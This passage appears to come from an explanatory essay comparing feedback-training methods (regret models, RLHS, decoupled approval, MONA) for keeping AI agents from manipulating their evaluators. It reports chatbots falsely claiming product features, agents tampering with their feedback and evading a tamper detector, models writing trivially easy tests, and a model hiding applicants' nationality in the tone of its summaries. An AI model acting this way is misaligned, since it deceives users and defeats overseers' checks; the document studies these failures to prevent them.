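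Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people online about a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted these preferences better than total reward did, and the reward functions it learned led to behaviour that better matched what people wanted. However, each move in the task always had the same result, so the study doesn't show whether people ignore luck. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how they are asked. Given the evidence on outcome bias, a developer shouldn't assume that people will judge the decision.

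The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise the best behaviour. If a reviewer wrongly thinks that specialists solve only 30% of hard tickets, answering directly will seem to have no regret, even though its true decision regret is 0.20.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object to the regret model for this reason. They assume instead that judges can roughly predict how well the agent would do if it kept its current policy. This is easier for the judges, who can watch that policy in action and don't have to know the best one.

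Judges who see only a short clip still have to predict most of what follows. If each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by 1%, an error in that prediction counts for 96% of its full size after a 5-step clip and 61% after a 50-step clip. But judges can compare fewer long clips for the same amount of viewing, which makes the estimates noisier. Assmus and colleagues found that clips of intermediate length worked best in some simulated robot tasks. Their experiments tested the training method on preferences generated by software, so the results don't show how people judge.

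### Actions that drop out of the record

Even unbiased judges have little evidence about an action the agent has stopped taking. Suppose the support assistant's usual way of handling a certain kind of ticket solves 60% of them, and a new way would solve 70%. The assistant tries the new way once and, if it fails, never uses it again. There is a 30% chance of this. The assistant then solves 10 fewer tickets in every 100 than it could, and it never finds out. Its predictions look accurate because it expects to solve 60% of the tickets and does.

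The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the new way solved only 50% of tickets but happened to work the first time, the assistant would keep using it and eventually see enough failures to correct its estimate. An agent that learns this way therefore tends to underestimate the actions it has abandoned.

More trials before the decision would help. If the assistant tries the new way ten times and drops it when fewer than six attempts succeed, the chance of wrongly abandoning it falls from 30% to 15%. With 100 trials and the same 60% threshold, it is about 1%.

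Training on hindsight judgements could preserve a mistaken preference for the usual way. A reviewer looking at a failed ticket would know of hundreds of successes for the usual way and one failure for the new way, and would probably conclude that the usual way had been the best choice. The model would then learn that conclusion.

In the proposal, a jury checks each new verdict before developers train on it. The jury consists of several earlier versions of the model, possibly with a human, and must agree almost unanimously that the verdict is safe and correct. This is a sensible protection against bad data, but jurors trained on the same records will be more confident about familiar actions. They may reject verdicts that would get the assistant to try the new way again. The assistant therefore needs to keep taking some actions at random, as in off-policy evaluation, and the reviewers need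 to see the results.

### When an action changes the verdict on itself

Suppose an agent can either do something good for its operator or do something bad that leaves the operator convinced it was right. If it does the bad thing, the operator will later call that the best action. The model's prediction will be correct whichever action it names, so accuracy alone can't make it choose the good one.

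The proposal includes a test of whether a training method produces models that try to make their predictions come true. A tester tells the model that if it answers "yes", she will put the queen of hearts on the table, and if it answers "no", she will put down a random card. She then asks whether the card will be a heart. "Yes" is certain to be correct, while "no" has a 75% chance. A model that tries to make its predictions come true is supposed to say "yes", and one that only predicts is supposed to say "no". But a model that only predicts and expects itself to answer "yes" should also say "yes", so the test can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of model.

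The proposed solution is to train the model on examples of this conflict. For instance, developers might tell the model to win a text game without exploiting a bug that would let it win, then train it on the legitimate moves. How well this works depends on whether the model applies what it learned to situations that look nothing like a game.

Manipulation can also spread without the model having any goal. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of the support assistant's ordinary replies and 90% of those that falsely reassure the customer. Developers train each new version on the previous version's approved replies, and it produces the two kinds in the same proportions. The odds of a falsely reassuring reply then grow by half with each round of training. If such replies make up 1% of the first version's output, they make up 57% after twelve rounds.

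Choosing examples by their verdicts can have the same effect as rewarding them, so mistakes in the data do more than make the model less capable. The jury could prevent this if its members recognised the false reassurance, but not if they believed it too.

### Showing evaluators what happens next

Chatbot developers face a version of this problem when they train on human ratings. If people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, the rating depends on the outcome they expect, and the chatbot can raise the rating by making them too optimistic. In RLHS, Liang and colleagues simulate what the user does next and the outcome, then show both to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

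Their main experiment used a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three items, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. After the conversation, the customer bought one item or none. The researchers defined true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the item didn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

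A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and the evaluators and simulated the outcomes. The researchers used 10,000 of its comparisons to train smaller chatbots. When trained on immediate feedback, one chatbot based on Llama 2 had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. When trained on simulated hindsight, it had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two items had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

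They then tested two finished chatbots, based on Llama 3 8B, with 200 people recruited online. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

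| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so immediate satisfaction would not have shown which chatbot served people better. The differences in the other three rows are unlikely to be due to chance. The effect also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up claims, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

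People who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating. If the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable purchase, they didn't find out, and their true utility was 0, the same as if no item had been suitable. A chatbot that discouraged every purchase would therefore have scored 0, which is higher than the one trained on immediate feedback. The chatbot trained with hindsight scored well above 0, so it did more than discourage purchases. But the regret rate measures only unhappiness with a purchase, not how much better another choice would have been.

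Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to deceive. If the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating a product's features. But an inaccurate simulator can still train the wrong behavior. At the support desk, if every simulated refund fixed the billing error, the assistant would learn to issue refunds whether or not they helped.

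Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70B model with the Llama 2 model behind the chatbot. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, but it is far easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than what a customer will do in the week after a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

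They also calculate how far ahead evaluators need to see. If each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, looking N steps ahead gives the difference in value between two policies to within γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this error bound is about 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. It covers the error from leaving out rewards after the last step shown, but not errors in the simulation itself.

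### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the agent's action from the supervisor's feedback in a different way. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to judge the other, and learns only from that judgement.

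Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1. A tampering action deserves 0, but it adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives at that step. The agent chooses each action half of the time. If it asks for a rating of the action it carries out, honesty gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupled approval, half of all ratings get the extra 10, whichever action they are about. Honesty then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to prefer honesty.

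The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented its feedback, and the agent could change that feedback by moving the blocks. For one family of learning algorithms, the results were:

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
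| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged a reward of only 1.0. A similar agent trained with penalties from a tampering detector learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to the level expected by accident, since even an agent whose training didn't use the blocks disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

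The theory assumes that tampering affects the ratings of all actions equally. This might be true if the assistant put the reviewer in a good mood, but not if it persuaded the reviewer that one particular wrong answer was right, since only that answer's rating would rise. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The supervisor also has to judge what would have happened after an action the agent didn't take, which the researchers admit may be harder. Their experiments avoided this difficulty because the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. With decoupled approval, reviewers at the support desk would have to judge what would have happened instead of an outcome they had observed, but they could also give opinions about actions too risky to try.

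### Rewarding foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues against judging an agent's steps by their real outcomes, because this can reward plans in which an early step makes a later one look better than it is. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a reason to set up such plans because it learns to maximise its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. The paper's method trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

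In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs could pass. The model trained with MONA had lower measured scores, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For example, it described the same finances more sceptically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's performance.

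The hidden signals returned when approval of a summary depended on an outcome. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the researchers rated the summary by that decision's score. The model being trained learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results. They present this as an objection to hindsight feedback, including the kind used in RLHS.

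An agent trained with MONA will tend to miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. A chatbot can still earn approval by telling people what they want to hear, which is the problem that RLHS reduced. The MONA paper intends the method for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check, and doesn't recommend it for the systems of 2025.

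The two studies support opposite advice because the AI could influence different things in each. In the shop, the chatbot could influence what customers expected but not whether a television had 8K resolution, so showing the outcome helped. In the loan experiment, the model's summary could influence the outcome used to judge it, so relying on the outcome did harm. A support desk has both problems, because ratings at the end of a chat reward confident wrong answers, and counting a ticket as solved when the customer stops writing rewards replies that make people give up.

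The desk could reduce both problems by having reviewers judge actions without knowing the result and checking their forecasts against outcomes the assistant can't easily fake, such as whether the billing error is still on the account a week later.
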